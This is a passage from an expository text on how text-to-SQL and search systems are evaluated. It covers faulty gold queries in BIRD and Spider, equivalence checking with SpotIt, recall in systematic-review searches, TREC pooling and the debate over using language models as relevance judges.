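where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they are not.

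BIRD, a widely used benchmark with more than 12,000 question-and-query pairs on 95 databases, treats $\mathrm{rows}(\cdot)$ as a set, so it ignores duplicates and order. If the manager asks for lost customers' email addresses, a query that lists every address twice passes. A query that returns the five best-selling products in the wrong order also passes.

Comparing results as sets can also reject correct queries. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking for the titles of any two papers by a certain author. The comparison rejects every pair of titles except the one the gold query happened to return. For such questions, they instead checked that the result had the right number of titles, all from the full list. For ordered lists, they compared the two result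 tables cell by cell.

Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that graders differ in how they handle columns, row order and empty results. A request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return IDs, names or both, yet most frameworks allow only one gold query.

A larger problem is that two different queries can return the same result on one database by coincidence. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the gold query averages a customer's order totals, while the generated query averages the prices of individual items. The two averages were equal because the customer had bought only one item per order.

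A BIRD question about Formula 1 has the same weakness. It asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, but the gold query sorts lap times as text. This puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000", so an eleven-minute lap would count as faster than a two-minute one. No lap in the database exposed the mistake. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected the question in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* and added a made-up driver with an eleven-minute lap so that queries with this bug would fail.

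### Running the queries on many databases

Adding one well-chosen row helps with one known bug. In 2020 Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed a more systematic method, the *distilled test suite*. It fills a benchmark's tables with random data many times and keeps a small set of databases that distinguish the gold query from slightly altered copies of it. *Test-suite accuracy* is the share of generated queries that agree with the gold query on every database in the set. This became Spider's official measure later that year.

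To measure what the extra databases add, Liu and colleagues compared the gold queries for different questions in Spider's development set. They found 688 pairs that returned identical results on the original database, but only three of those pairs agreed on every database in the suite. They also made small edits to gold queries, such as dropping a condition or flipping a comparison. Of 832 edited queries whose results differed from the gold query's on at least one database in the suite, 7% still matched it on the original database.

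Random data can still miss a difference that shows up only under a rare combination of values. It can also separate two queries over a difference that doesn't matter in practice. A generator built without the business's rules may produce a customer who cancelled before signing up, and two queries that differ only in how they treat that customer will count as different.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

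Ideally a checker would establish that two queries return the same result on every possible database. No program can do this for all pairs of SQL queries, which makes the problem *undecidable*. A search through larger and larger databases will eventually find a difference if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. Some provers can confirm equivalence on all databases, but only for a limited part of SQL that leaves out many features ordinary queries use. When two queries differ, these provers can't produce a database that shows it.

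*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its search to databases with at most $K$ rows in each table, and looks for one on which the two queries give different results.

Their own toy example has a table with a numeric column `id` and two queries, one for every id above 1 and the other for every id above 2. SpotIt begins with databases that have one row per table. It leaves the row's id as an unknown, $x$, and writes each query's result in terms of $x$:

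$$r_1 = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > 1 \\ \text{nothing} & \text{if } x \le 1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_2 = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > 2 \\ \text{nothing} & \text{if } x \le 2 \end{cases}$$

It then adds the condition $r_1 \neq r_2$ and passes the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The only solution here is $x = 2$. On a database with a single row whose id is 2, the query for ids above 1 returns 2 and the query for ids above 2 returns nothing.

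If the solver finds no solution, the queries agree on every database with one row per table, and SpotIt then tries two rows, and so on up to five. Five rows seems to be enough for most purposes. Going from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going past three exposed few more. Some differences only appear in larger tables. For example, "more than ten orders" and "at least ten orders" give the same answer on any table with fewer than ten orders.

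Before reporting a difference, SpotIt runs both queries on the new database in an ordinary database engine, because the formula only approximates some SQL operations and doesn't capture how an engine orders tied rows. These runs confirmed a difference on between 93% and 96% of the solver's databases. Finding one took less than four seconds on average.

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 BIRD development questions. They ran SpotIt on every query that had passed BIRD's own check. When a database distinguishes one system's query from the reference query, a variant called SpotIt+ also tries that database on the other systems' queries for the same question.

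| System | Execution accuracy (%) | SpotIt (%) | SpotIt+ (%) | Rank before and after SpotIt+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32 | 58.80 | 57.82 | 1 → 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 59.84 | 59.13 | 2 → 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 55.87 | 55.02 | 3 → 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 59.45 | 59.00 | 4 → 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17 | 58.54 | 57.95 | 5 → 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 56.58 | 55.80 | 6 → 5 |
| OmniSQL | 66.88 | 54.69 | 54.04 | 7 → 7 |
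| GSR | 66.49 | 54.56 | 53.72 | 8 → 8 |
| CHESS | 63.62 | 52.87 | 52.35 | 9 → 9 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43 | 51.37 | 50.98 | 10 → 10 |

Every system lost between 10 and 14 percentage points. The top system lost 207 queries, nearly one in five of those that had passed. The lower scores may still overstate agreement with the gold queries, because a query still counted as passing when SpotIt ran out of time or met a SQL feature it didn't support.

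The separating databases aren't always realistic either. One contains a patient born on 1 January 1000. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which Tremante and others take constraints from the database design, so that the solver returns only databases a real organisation could hold.

### When the gold query is wrong

A lower SpotIt score means that a system's queries agree less often with the gold queries, which indicates more mistakes only if the gold queries are right. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 of the top system's 207 queries for which SpotIt had found a separating database. The gold query was wrong in most of the sample, the generated query was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. If the same proportions hold for all 207 queries, about 54 were real errors, which account for roughly 3.5 of the 13.5 points the top system lost.

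The gold query looks especially suspect when every system's query gives a different result from it. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's check but gave different results from the gold query on some other database. The gold query had a problem in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

One faulty gold query answers the question "Which is the youngest patient with an abnormal anti-ribonuclear protein level?" The laboratory table records normal results as `-` or `+-`, so the query has to exclude both. The annotator wrote this condition:

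`WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'`

A database engine splits the gold query's condition into two, "the result is not `-`" and the text `+-`, although it makes sense as one condition in English. The engine treats the text as false, so it has no effect, and the query counts patients with a `+-` result as abnormal. One generated query correctly used `NOT laboratory.rnp IN ('-', '+-')`. Both queries return the birth date 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. SpotIt told them apart with a single patient whose only laboratory result was `+-`. The gold query returned that patient's birth date, and the generated query returned nothing. All ten systems disagreed with the gold query on this question, and all ten would have been marked wrong on a database that exposed the difference.

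Another question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behcet disease were not admitted to hospital. The gold query counts examinations, so a patient with two examinations counts twice, while the generated query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. It is less clear here which query is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues classify the question as ambiguous, because someone interested in the hospital's workload might want the number of visits.

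The phrase "how many male patients" seems to mean a count of patients, and a stricter reviewer might call the gold query wrong. The number of mismatches attributed to ambiguity rather than annotation error therefore depends partly on who classifies them.

Other groups examined different mismatches and also found that errors in the benchmark caused most of them. Alrashed and colleagues audited Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, and traced more than two-thirds of apparent system failures to flawed labels. Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge the answers of two models without knowing which answers had passed the test suite.

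| Model | Judged wrong among answers that passed the suite | Judged wrong among answers that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL, 32B | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL, 32B | 15.1% | 36.3% |

So an answer that matched the gold query on dozens of databases had about a one in six chance of being wrong, and most of the answers that didn't match it were not judged wrong. Testing on more databases makes the comparison with the gold query more accurate, but it can't show whether the gold query answers the question.

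### Auditing the gold queries

BIRD's maintainers have corrected some of its errors. According to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, GPT-4's score on the development set rose from 46.35% to 49.15% after a clean-up in September 2023, with no change to the model.

Jin and colleagues still found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) they audited in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from the development set. They also audited the 121 examples with public gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much longer queries, and found errors in 76 (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four types, and one example can have several.

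| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | The question excludes the boundary values and the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the database design | The query counts school districts as schools | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong | The annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
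| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Misreading the data is the most common error in both benchmarks, and reading the query alone won't reveal it. Someone has to look in the tables and notice, for instance, that a column the annotators had labelled "unuseful" marks each row as a school or a district.

To find such errors, Jin and colleagues built a review agent on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent runs a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, then uses the result to choose the next test. It writes a report after at most 30 rounds. Two of the researchers independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in the same databases and added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

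The agent flagged 274 BIRD examples, of which 228 (83%) had a real error, at an average cost of 44 cents per example reviewed. Estimates of how many errors it misses vary widely. It caught 138 of the 161 errors (86%) on Arcwise's list. But when Zhu and colleagues used it on about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set, it caught only 24.5% of the errors they eventually found. In that study, SQL experts checked every example against a detailed checklist, in up to four rounds, and corrected 52.1% of the gold queries.

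Checklists of this kind catch subtle faults, such as a query that ignores ties or includes missing values, and Arcwise's list may have contained more of the obvious ones. The model behind the agent is also more than a year old. Still, if this agent finds no faults in an example, that is weak evidence that the example is sound.

### What correction does to the scores

An error in a benchmark example doesn't always make the verdict wrong. A faulty gold query can still return the right result on the test database, and some of the errors are in the questions. Jin and colleagues took 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They changed the gold query in 41 of these, and in 6 they altered the database so that a wrong query would no longer pass by coincidence. They ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. On average, the corrections changed the verdict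 from wrong to right on 16 of a system's 100 answers and from right to wrong on 8.

CHESS, one of the 16 systems, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 cases it gained a point only because the researchers had corrected the gold query. In five of those 12, the annotator had left out the keyword `DISTINCT` when counting, the same mistake that inflated the manager's number of lost customers. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it lost points it had received under the original gold queries for leaving out `DISTINCT` in the same places as the annotator.

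CHESS's score had fallen to 52% under SpotIt, and it stayed in ninth place out of ten. SpotIt compares queries more strictly but keeps the original gold queries, and a correct query can't be equivalent to a wrong gold query. A benchmark that adopted stricter comparison without correcting its gold queries could penalise some of its best systems.

Jin and colleagues also compared how the 16 systems ranked before and after correction, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the uncorrected sample of 100 had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, which suggests the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation between the rankings on the uncorrected and corrected versions of the sample was 0.32.

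That figure comes from only 16 systems, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Many of the systems also had similar scores, so small changes could move them several places. GSR gained slightly but still dropped from fourth to thirteenth because others gained more. Even so, the original ranking would have been a poor guide for choosing a system, since its top two fell to seventh and eleventh.

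### What a score near 80% can mean

In June 2026 Google announced that Gemini-SQL2 had reached 80.04% execution accuracy on BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the leaderboard was 82% by late August. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

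The best systems appear to get about one question in five wrong and score 11 points below people. Google Cloud has said that gains become harder as a system approaches human performance. Wrong gold queries would also slow progress, as broken tasks do in coding benchmarks.

Suppose the gold result is wrong for a share $w$ of the questions. A system that answered everything correctly would score only

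$$\mathrm{EX}_{\text{perfect}} = 1 - w.$$

Experts corrected 16.1% of the Mini-Dev gold queries, leaving the questions unchanged. If the original version of each corrected query returned a wrong result on the test database, a perfect system would score about 84%. Klopfenstein and colleagues reach a similar figure from the 294 of their 1,533 questions on which the top system and at least eight of the other nine failed BIRD's own check. If the gold query was wrong every time, the best possible score is about 81%. That assumption is generous to the systems, since those built on similar models may well share the same weaknesses.

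A system that scores near 80% could therefore be almost always right, or it could be right less than 80% of the time and gain points by repeating the annotators' mistakes. In the study by Jin and colleagues, correcting annotation mistakes changed scores by amounts ranging from a 4-point drop to a 19-point rise. Changes in that range would put an 80% system between 76% and 99%.

The leaderboard uses a hidden test set that outsiders can't audit. If 16% of its gold results were wrong, people working independently would be unlikely to match 93% of them. Either the hidden set has fewer errors than Mini-Dev, or the people who set the human mark had the same habits as the annotators.

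Scores on corrected gold queries are easier to interpret. On a corrected version of Mini-Dev, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-eighties. Their own model, trained on corrected examples, reached 93.0% when its answer was the most common result from 16 attempts. They call this human-level accuracy, but the human score came from different questions and was measured against uncorrected gold queries.

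### Asking the user

When a question has two reasonable readings, correcting the gold query cannot settle which one was meant. Only the manager can say which customers count as lost. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that real users' questions arrive without a gold query, so nobody can compute execution accuracy for them without paying annotators.

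BIRD avoids much of this by attaching notes to its questions, such as one defining "sodium-free" as a sodium value of exactly zero. These notes can make clarifying questions unnecessary, but only if the model follows them. One model in training took "sodium-free" to mean less than 5 despite the note. Zhu and colleagues attributed 8 of the 33 failures they inspected to ignored notes.

*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether models can clarify deliberately ambiguous questions in conversation with a simulated user and then handle follow-up requests. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the benchmark's 600 tasks when the conversation followed a fixed format and 17.00% when the model could decide what to do next.

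Newer models do better on parts of the benchmark, but asking more clarifying questions isn't enough. In October 2026 AtScale, a company that sells software for storing shared business definitions, published results for seven models on 410 of the benchmark's business questions. Without the company's product, the leading models answered fewer than four in ten correctly, even with a business glossary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most clarifying questions but had the lowest pass rate on follow-up requests, 10.2%. With the product, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on questions with a verifiable answer rose from 46% to 93%. AtScale has an interest in showing a large gain, but it is plausible that a model does better when it can look up an agreed definition of "active customer" than when it has to work one out from column names.

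A clarifying question is most useful when the possible answers lead to different results. SpotIt's method could help find such questions because it works on any two queries, although Klopfenstein and colleagues always compared a generated query with a gold query. A system could write one query for each reading of the request and use the solver to find a small database on which the queries return different results. For the Behcet question, that database might contain one patient with two examinations, and the system could ask the user whether the count should be one or two. A hospital administrator could answer without knowing any SQL. The manager could also say whether a customer who cancelled in April and came back in May counts as lost.

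This works only if the system generates both readings. If it doesn't, it may still detect an error and decline to answer. Alrashed and colleagues built checks that need no gold query and flagged 64% of a strong system's wrong queries. For a flagged query, the system can report low confidence and suggest that the question may need rewording. The other 36% would still reach the user as plausible numbers.

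## Why search results do not reveal what the search missed

Someone who suspects a SQL query is wrong can count the lost customers by hand and compare, but a search rarely allows such a check. The manager's model searched the 40,000 support tickets for "cancel" and "refund", which work well only if departing customers use those words. Anyone judging the search can see the tickets it returned but has no list of all the tickets it should have returned.

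### Precision and recall

Researchers describe the quality of a search with two numbers. *Precision* is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. If $A$ is the set of returned documents and $R$ the set of relevant ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Including an irrelevant ticket in the results is a false accept, which lowers precision, while leaving out a relevant one is a false reject, which lowers recall.

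Reading the 60 tickets that the manager's search returned is enough to calculate the search's precision. If 30 are relevant, precision is 0.50. Calculating recall also requires the size of $R$, which depends on tickets nobody has read. Suppose other searches found 10 more relevant tickets, so the firm knows of 40. Recall then appears to be 30/40, or 0.75. If the archive contains another 60 relevant tickets that nobody has read, recall is actually 30/100, or 0.30, but the search results are the same either way.

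Reading a random sample of the unread tickets is of limited help. The 60 relevant tickets the search missed make up about 0.15% of the unread archive, so a sample of 400 will contain none of them more than half the time. If a sample of 400 contains no relevant tickets, the unread archive could still hold about 300 (at 95% confidence), which would put recall at only 9%.

### Searches where a missed study matters

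In medicine, a missed study can change the advice doctors give. A *systematic review* gathers every study it can on a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers usually search databases such as PubMed with a *Boolean query*, which joins terms with AND, OR and NOT. The query `(insomnia OR sleeplessness) AND melatonin` finds studies that mention melatonin and at least one of the two sleep terms. It misses a melatonin study that mentions only "trouble falling asleep", and reviewers can't tell from the results that the study exists.

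To avoid missing relevant records, specialist librarians can spend weeks on one query and accept many irrelevant results. Klerings (2025), in *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, reports a median recall of 88% for human-written queries and a precision of 2%, which means reviewers look at about 50 records for each relevant one.

Early language models wrote these queries badly. In the studies Klerings reviewed, average recall ranged from 4% to 44% for general-purpose models working from a prompt alone. In two pilot studies, models trained further for the task reached recalls of 92% and 97%, but with precisions of 0.15% and 0.03%. At a precision of 0.03%, a reviewer would have to look at more than 3,000 records for each relevant study.

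Some of the early failures came from invalid queries. Two research groups had tested similar models on the same reviews, and one reported a best recall of about 0.50 while the other reported 0.15. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, point out that the second group hadn't checked whether the queries were valid. A query with an unclosed bracket returns nothing, so its recall is zero. When Wang and colleagues checked the syntax and let the model try again after an error, the same version of GPT-3.5 reached a recall between 0.34 and 0.51, depending on the prompt. A program can check the syntax of a search query as reliably as a database checks the syntax of SQL.

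Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, trained a small open model on the task by reinforcement learning. The model wrote queries for about 33,000 published reviews, and the training program ran each query on PubMed and counted how many of the review's included studies came back. With recall $r$ and precision $p$, the main part of the score was

$$M\left[\,r + r^{\alpha}\log_{101}(1+100p)\right],$$

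where $M$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how much precision counts when recall is low. The factor $r^{\alpha}$ keeps a query from earning much for precision until it finds most of the studies. The logarithm gives the most credit for the first improvements, so a precision of 3% already earns 30% of what perfect precision would.

They compared the result with expert queries and larger models on 72 older reviews:

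| Who wrote the query | Average recall | Reviews with recall above 90% | Average precision | Records returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.85 | 79% | 2% | 14,327 |
| AutoBool (best recall) | 0.84 | 51% | 5% | 818 |
| OpenAI o3 (best recall) | 0.75 | 40% | 9% | 663 |
| GPT-4o (best recall) | 0.53 | 19% | 11% | 536 |

AutoBool nearly matched the experts' average recall and returned about a seventeenth as many records. But its queries found more than 90% of the included studies for only 51% of the reviews, compared with 79% for the experts' queries. That difference matters to reviewers, and average recall doesn't show it. On 1,000 reviews chosen to be newer than the model's training data, AutoBool's average recall was 0.70.

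Newer general-purpose models may do better without special training. *CAN AI GENERATE COMPREHENSIVE, ROBUST, AND EFFICIENT SEARCH STRATEGIES* (Aggarwal, Kamboj and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three completed reviews. The model's queries found every included study and returned 48% to 73% fewer records than the human-written ones. After a person removed some of the suggested terms, the reduction rose to between 78% and 87%, and the queries still found every study. Three reviews are a very small sample, and two of the four authors work for EasySLR, whose platform they were testing.

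All these experiments judge a search against the "included studies", which are the ones that the original reviewers found and accepted. If a model's query finds a relevant study that the reviewers never saw, it counts as irrelevant. A study that both searches missed doesn't count at all. A recall of 100% therefore means only that the new search found everything useful that the old one had found. Klerings describes two evaluations in which Elicit, an AI search platform, found a few relevant articles that the Boolean searches had missed. Such platforms are useful as a second search but not as a replacement, since on average they found only 20% to 44% of the relevant literature.

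Checking a search against known studies is even less informative when those studies helped shape the search. The search in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found 145 of 146 eligible studies that were already known. But its search terms were chosen partly using studies that an earlier version had missed, so the review does not treat this figure as an estimate of recall. A recheck of 50 randomly selected records that had initially been passed over found no more eligible studies, which is compatible with up to about 6% of such records being eligible.

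Another approach drops most of the query and has a model screen the records directly. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find randomised trials and compared it with a standard Boolean filter, which missed one article. Screening every record removes the risk of choosing the wrong search terms. The model can still misread a record, but a person can look through the ones it rejected.

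### Judging a pool instead of a collection

Researchers compare search systems using a *test collection*, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics that describe what somebody wants to know, and relevance judgments. In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, which established the method, assessors judged every document for every topic, but modern collections are far too large for that.

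The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses *pooling*, which Soboroff (2024) describes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Each participating system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. The organisers merge the top results from all the lists into a pool, and the person who wrote the topic judges every document in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

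The pool is a tiny part of the collection. In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents that a search has found. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the track's collection held 113.5 million passages. For the topics that assessors judged entirely by hand, the average pool held 332 passages, or about three in every million.

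This works better than it sounds because search systems tend to agree on relevant documents. At TREC-8, a relevant document appeared in the results of 11 systems on average, and an irrelevant one in the results of 3. Comparing systems is also easier than measuring their recall. Suppose a pool contains 40 relevant documents, of which system A found 30 and system B found 20. Their recall within the pool is 0.75 and 0.50. If both systems missed another 60 relevant documents outside the pool, their true recall is only 0.30 and 0.20, but A still ranks ahead of B.

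Measured recall can underrate a system that is tested after the judging is over. Suppose system C works differently from the first two and finds 5 of the 40 relevant documents in the pool and 35 of the 60 outside it. Its true recall is 0.40, the best of the three, but its measured recall is 0.125. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn that many established test collections are becoming less useful for this reason. Newer systems, such as those that match documents by meaning instead of by shared words, often return documents that no assessor has seen.

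### When assessors disagree

Even inside the pool, relevance depends on who is judging. One reader of the support tickets might count "if the price goes up again we'll look elsewhere" as a reason for leaving, and another might call it ordinary grumbling.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST studied how much disagreement between assessors matters, in work published in 1998 and more fully in 2000. As Soboroff recounts, people judged individual documents differently, but this hardly affected how the systems ranked, probably because the disagreements didn't favour any particular system. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. An odd judgment may hurt one system on one topic and another on the next, and over dozens of topics these effects mostly cancel out.

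Soboroff and two colleagues tested the limits of this in 2001 by labelling random documents from the pool as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random labels rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems. The best systems are good partly because they find relevant documents that others miss, and this lowered their scores. A ranking can stay accurate despite a lot of error in the judgments, provided the errors are unrelated to how the systems work.

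### Why clicks mislead

Search companies also have a cheaper kind of evidence, because they can see which results people click on. Upadhyay and colleagues note that labels taken from such logs are often noisy. They are also biased, because people look at the top of the page first. In a simple model, the chance of a click on the result at rank $k$ is

$$P(\text{click}) = e_k \times a,$$

where $e_k$ is the chance that the user looks at that rank and $a$ is the chance that they click on the result once they have seen it. Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 15% at the eighth, and the two results are equally attractive, with $a = 0.4$. The first will get clicks from 36% of users and the eighth from 6%. A system that learned from the raw counts would conclude that the first result was six times better and keep it on top.

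A company can correct for this if it knows $e_k$, for instance because it sometimes shuffles the results. But $e_k$ is zero for a document the search never showed, so no correction can recover what users would have thought of it. Clicks also depend on the title and preview text. A misleading title attracts clicks, and users may not click a result if its preview already answers their question.

### Can a model judge relevance?

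If a language model could do the assessors' work, pools could be much larger and new documents could be judged immediately. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for this at its search engine, Bing, since late 2022. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces the Bing method, gives a model a query and a passage. It instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model returns a grade from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least a partial answer).

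Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, in the 2024 RAG track. The test covered 77 runs from 19 teams, where a run is one system's results for all the topics. NIST assessors judged the pooled passages for 27 topics entirely by hand, and UMBRELA graded the same passages. The researchers then ranked the runs with each set of judgments, using NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

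To compare the rankings they used *Kendall's tau*. If two rankings put a share $d$ of all pairs of systems in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = 1 - 2d.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed ones a tau of −1. Tau here was 0.89, so the assessors and UMBRELA disagreed about which system was better in only 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's judgments could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC.

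The agreement was weaker on individual topics, where tau averaged 0.55. UMBRELA was also more lenient. Both it and the assessors gave the top grade to 263 passages, but UMBRELA gave it to another 384 that the assessors put one grade lower. For a query about the changes Marius made in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to quiz clues that described Marius without naming him, and the assessor called the passage irrelevant. The assessors weren't always the better judges. For a query about cancer rates "on the east coast", one of them gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent.

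The researchers also tried two ways of combining people and the model. In one, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded as irrelevant. In the other, they also saw its grades and could change them. Neither produced rankings that agreed noticeably better with the fully manual ones, so the human help seemed to add little. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because each method covered a different set of about 30 topics, and differences between the topics could have hidden a difference between the methods.

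### The case against replacing assessors

In 2023, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues reported similar agreement in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, with a tau of 0.86 between human judgments and those of GPT-3.5 on an earlier TREC track. But they drew the opposite conclusion and argued against giving up human assessment, partly because a model might have unknown biases and would end up grading the output of other models.

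Two of that group, Clarke and Dietz, renewed the argument after the 2024 track in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024, last revised January 2026). They accept that overall agreement is high but object that it comes largely from pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. Researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and among the top 20 systems tau was only 0.51. UMBRELA's top system came fifth in the human assessors' ranking, and the assessors' top system came sixth in UMBRELA's.

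Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the best systems have similar scores and 27 topics is a small sample for separating them. It is also unclear how well two human assessors would have agreed on the top 20, because NIST didn't have the budget or time for a second set of judgments. The figure of 0.51 may therefore be due as much to the size of the experiment as to the model.

Their second experiment is harder to explain away. Clarke and Dietz asked what would happen if every team built UMBRELA into its system. They took each submitted run and reordered its passages by UMBRELA's grades. According to the human judgments, this improved the systems, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But then they ranked the improved systems with UMBRELA and with the human judgments, and the two rankings agreed less than before:

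| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The negative tau is weak evidence because it comes from only five systems. Five systems form ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means that the two rankings disagreed on seven of them. Two random orderings would disagree on at least seven about a quarter of the time. UMBRELA's ranking was therefore of little use for identifying the best of the top five, but there is no good evidence that it systematically ranked worse systems higher. The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 is much more reliable because it is based on 60 systems.

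Twelve of the reordered systems had near-perfect scores above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human judgments. A system that sorts its results by the judge's own grades can lose points only for passages it failed to retrieve. The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used the same grades as the evaluation. In a milder case from practice, Clarke's team entered a run designed to exploit automatic judging, and it ranked far higher with UMBRELA than with the human assessors.

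Voorhees's result doesn't carry over to model judges. Human assessors disagree in ways that have little to do with how a search system works, so their differences average out. A model's errors follow patterns that a search system can share, so adding more topics would not remove them. Soboroff cites evidence that models tend to accept irrelevant passages that contain words from the query, which is also a typical mistake of search systems. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Balog and colleagues that found a substantial bias in model judges towards systems that use language models for ranking.

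### A ceiling on what the judge can measure

Soboroff's objection would apply even if nobody had built the judge into a system. As with faulty gold queries in SQL, a system loses points wherever it is right and the answer key is wrong, so no system can score higher than the key. Suppose a model judge marks 100 passages as relevant, of which 10 are not, and rejects 10 others that are. A system that returns exactly the 100 passages people would want scores 90%, while one that copies the judge scores 100%. A better model released later will look worse than the judge wherever it corrects the judge's mistakes.

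Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments impose the same kind of ceiling. Assessors make mistakes, and a system that avoids those mistakes loses points. But search systems exist to serve people, so human performance, unlike that of last year's model, is a sensible ideal to measure them against.

Soboroff also argues that a model good enough to judge relevance should do the searching itself. One answer is that a judge can take more time than the systems it grades, and so could be better than they are. A large model can spend several seconds on each of 332 passages, but a search engine can't do that for 113 million. Soboroff regards this as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. The reordering experiment suggests it is already partly solved, since a system only needs to apply the judge to its top results. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that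 has information the systems lack, such as one trained on human judgments for the same topics.

### Judges that become parts of the systems

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes how the field could get into this position without anyone cheating. Researchers first validate a judge on systems that don't contain it and find that it agrees well with people. That encourages developers to use the same kind of judge inside their systems, to reorder results or select training data. The systems do improve, but the judge is now grading systems that have adapted to it, so the earlier validation no longer applies. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral and expects it could lead companies and researchers to adopt inferior systems.

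Combining several models or varying the prompts helps an evaluator only until developers build the same techniques into their systems. Developers can't build a human assessor into a system as a reusable component, but they can train on old human judgments, so Dietz calls for fresh judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. The 2024 data support the early steps of the spiral well, but the last step, in which worse systems win out, is still a prediction.

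TREC has responded with a shared test of automatic judges, described in *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen, Dietz and colleagues, 2026). Several TREC tracks contribute their topics and the answers that participating systems wrote. Developers submit judges that grade these answers while the human assessments are still secret, so no model can have trained on them. The organisers then compare each judge's ranking of the systems with the official one. They plan to repeat the test with new topics and systems.

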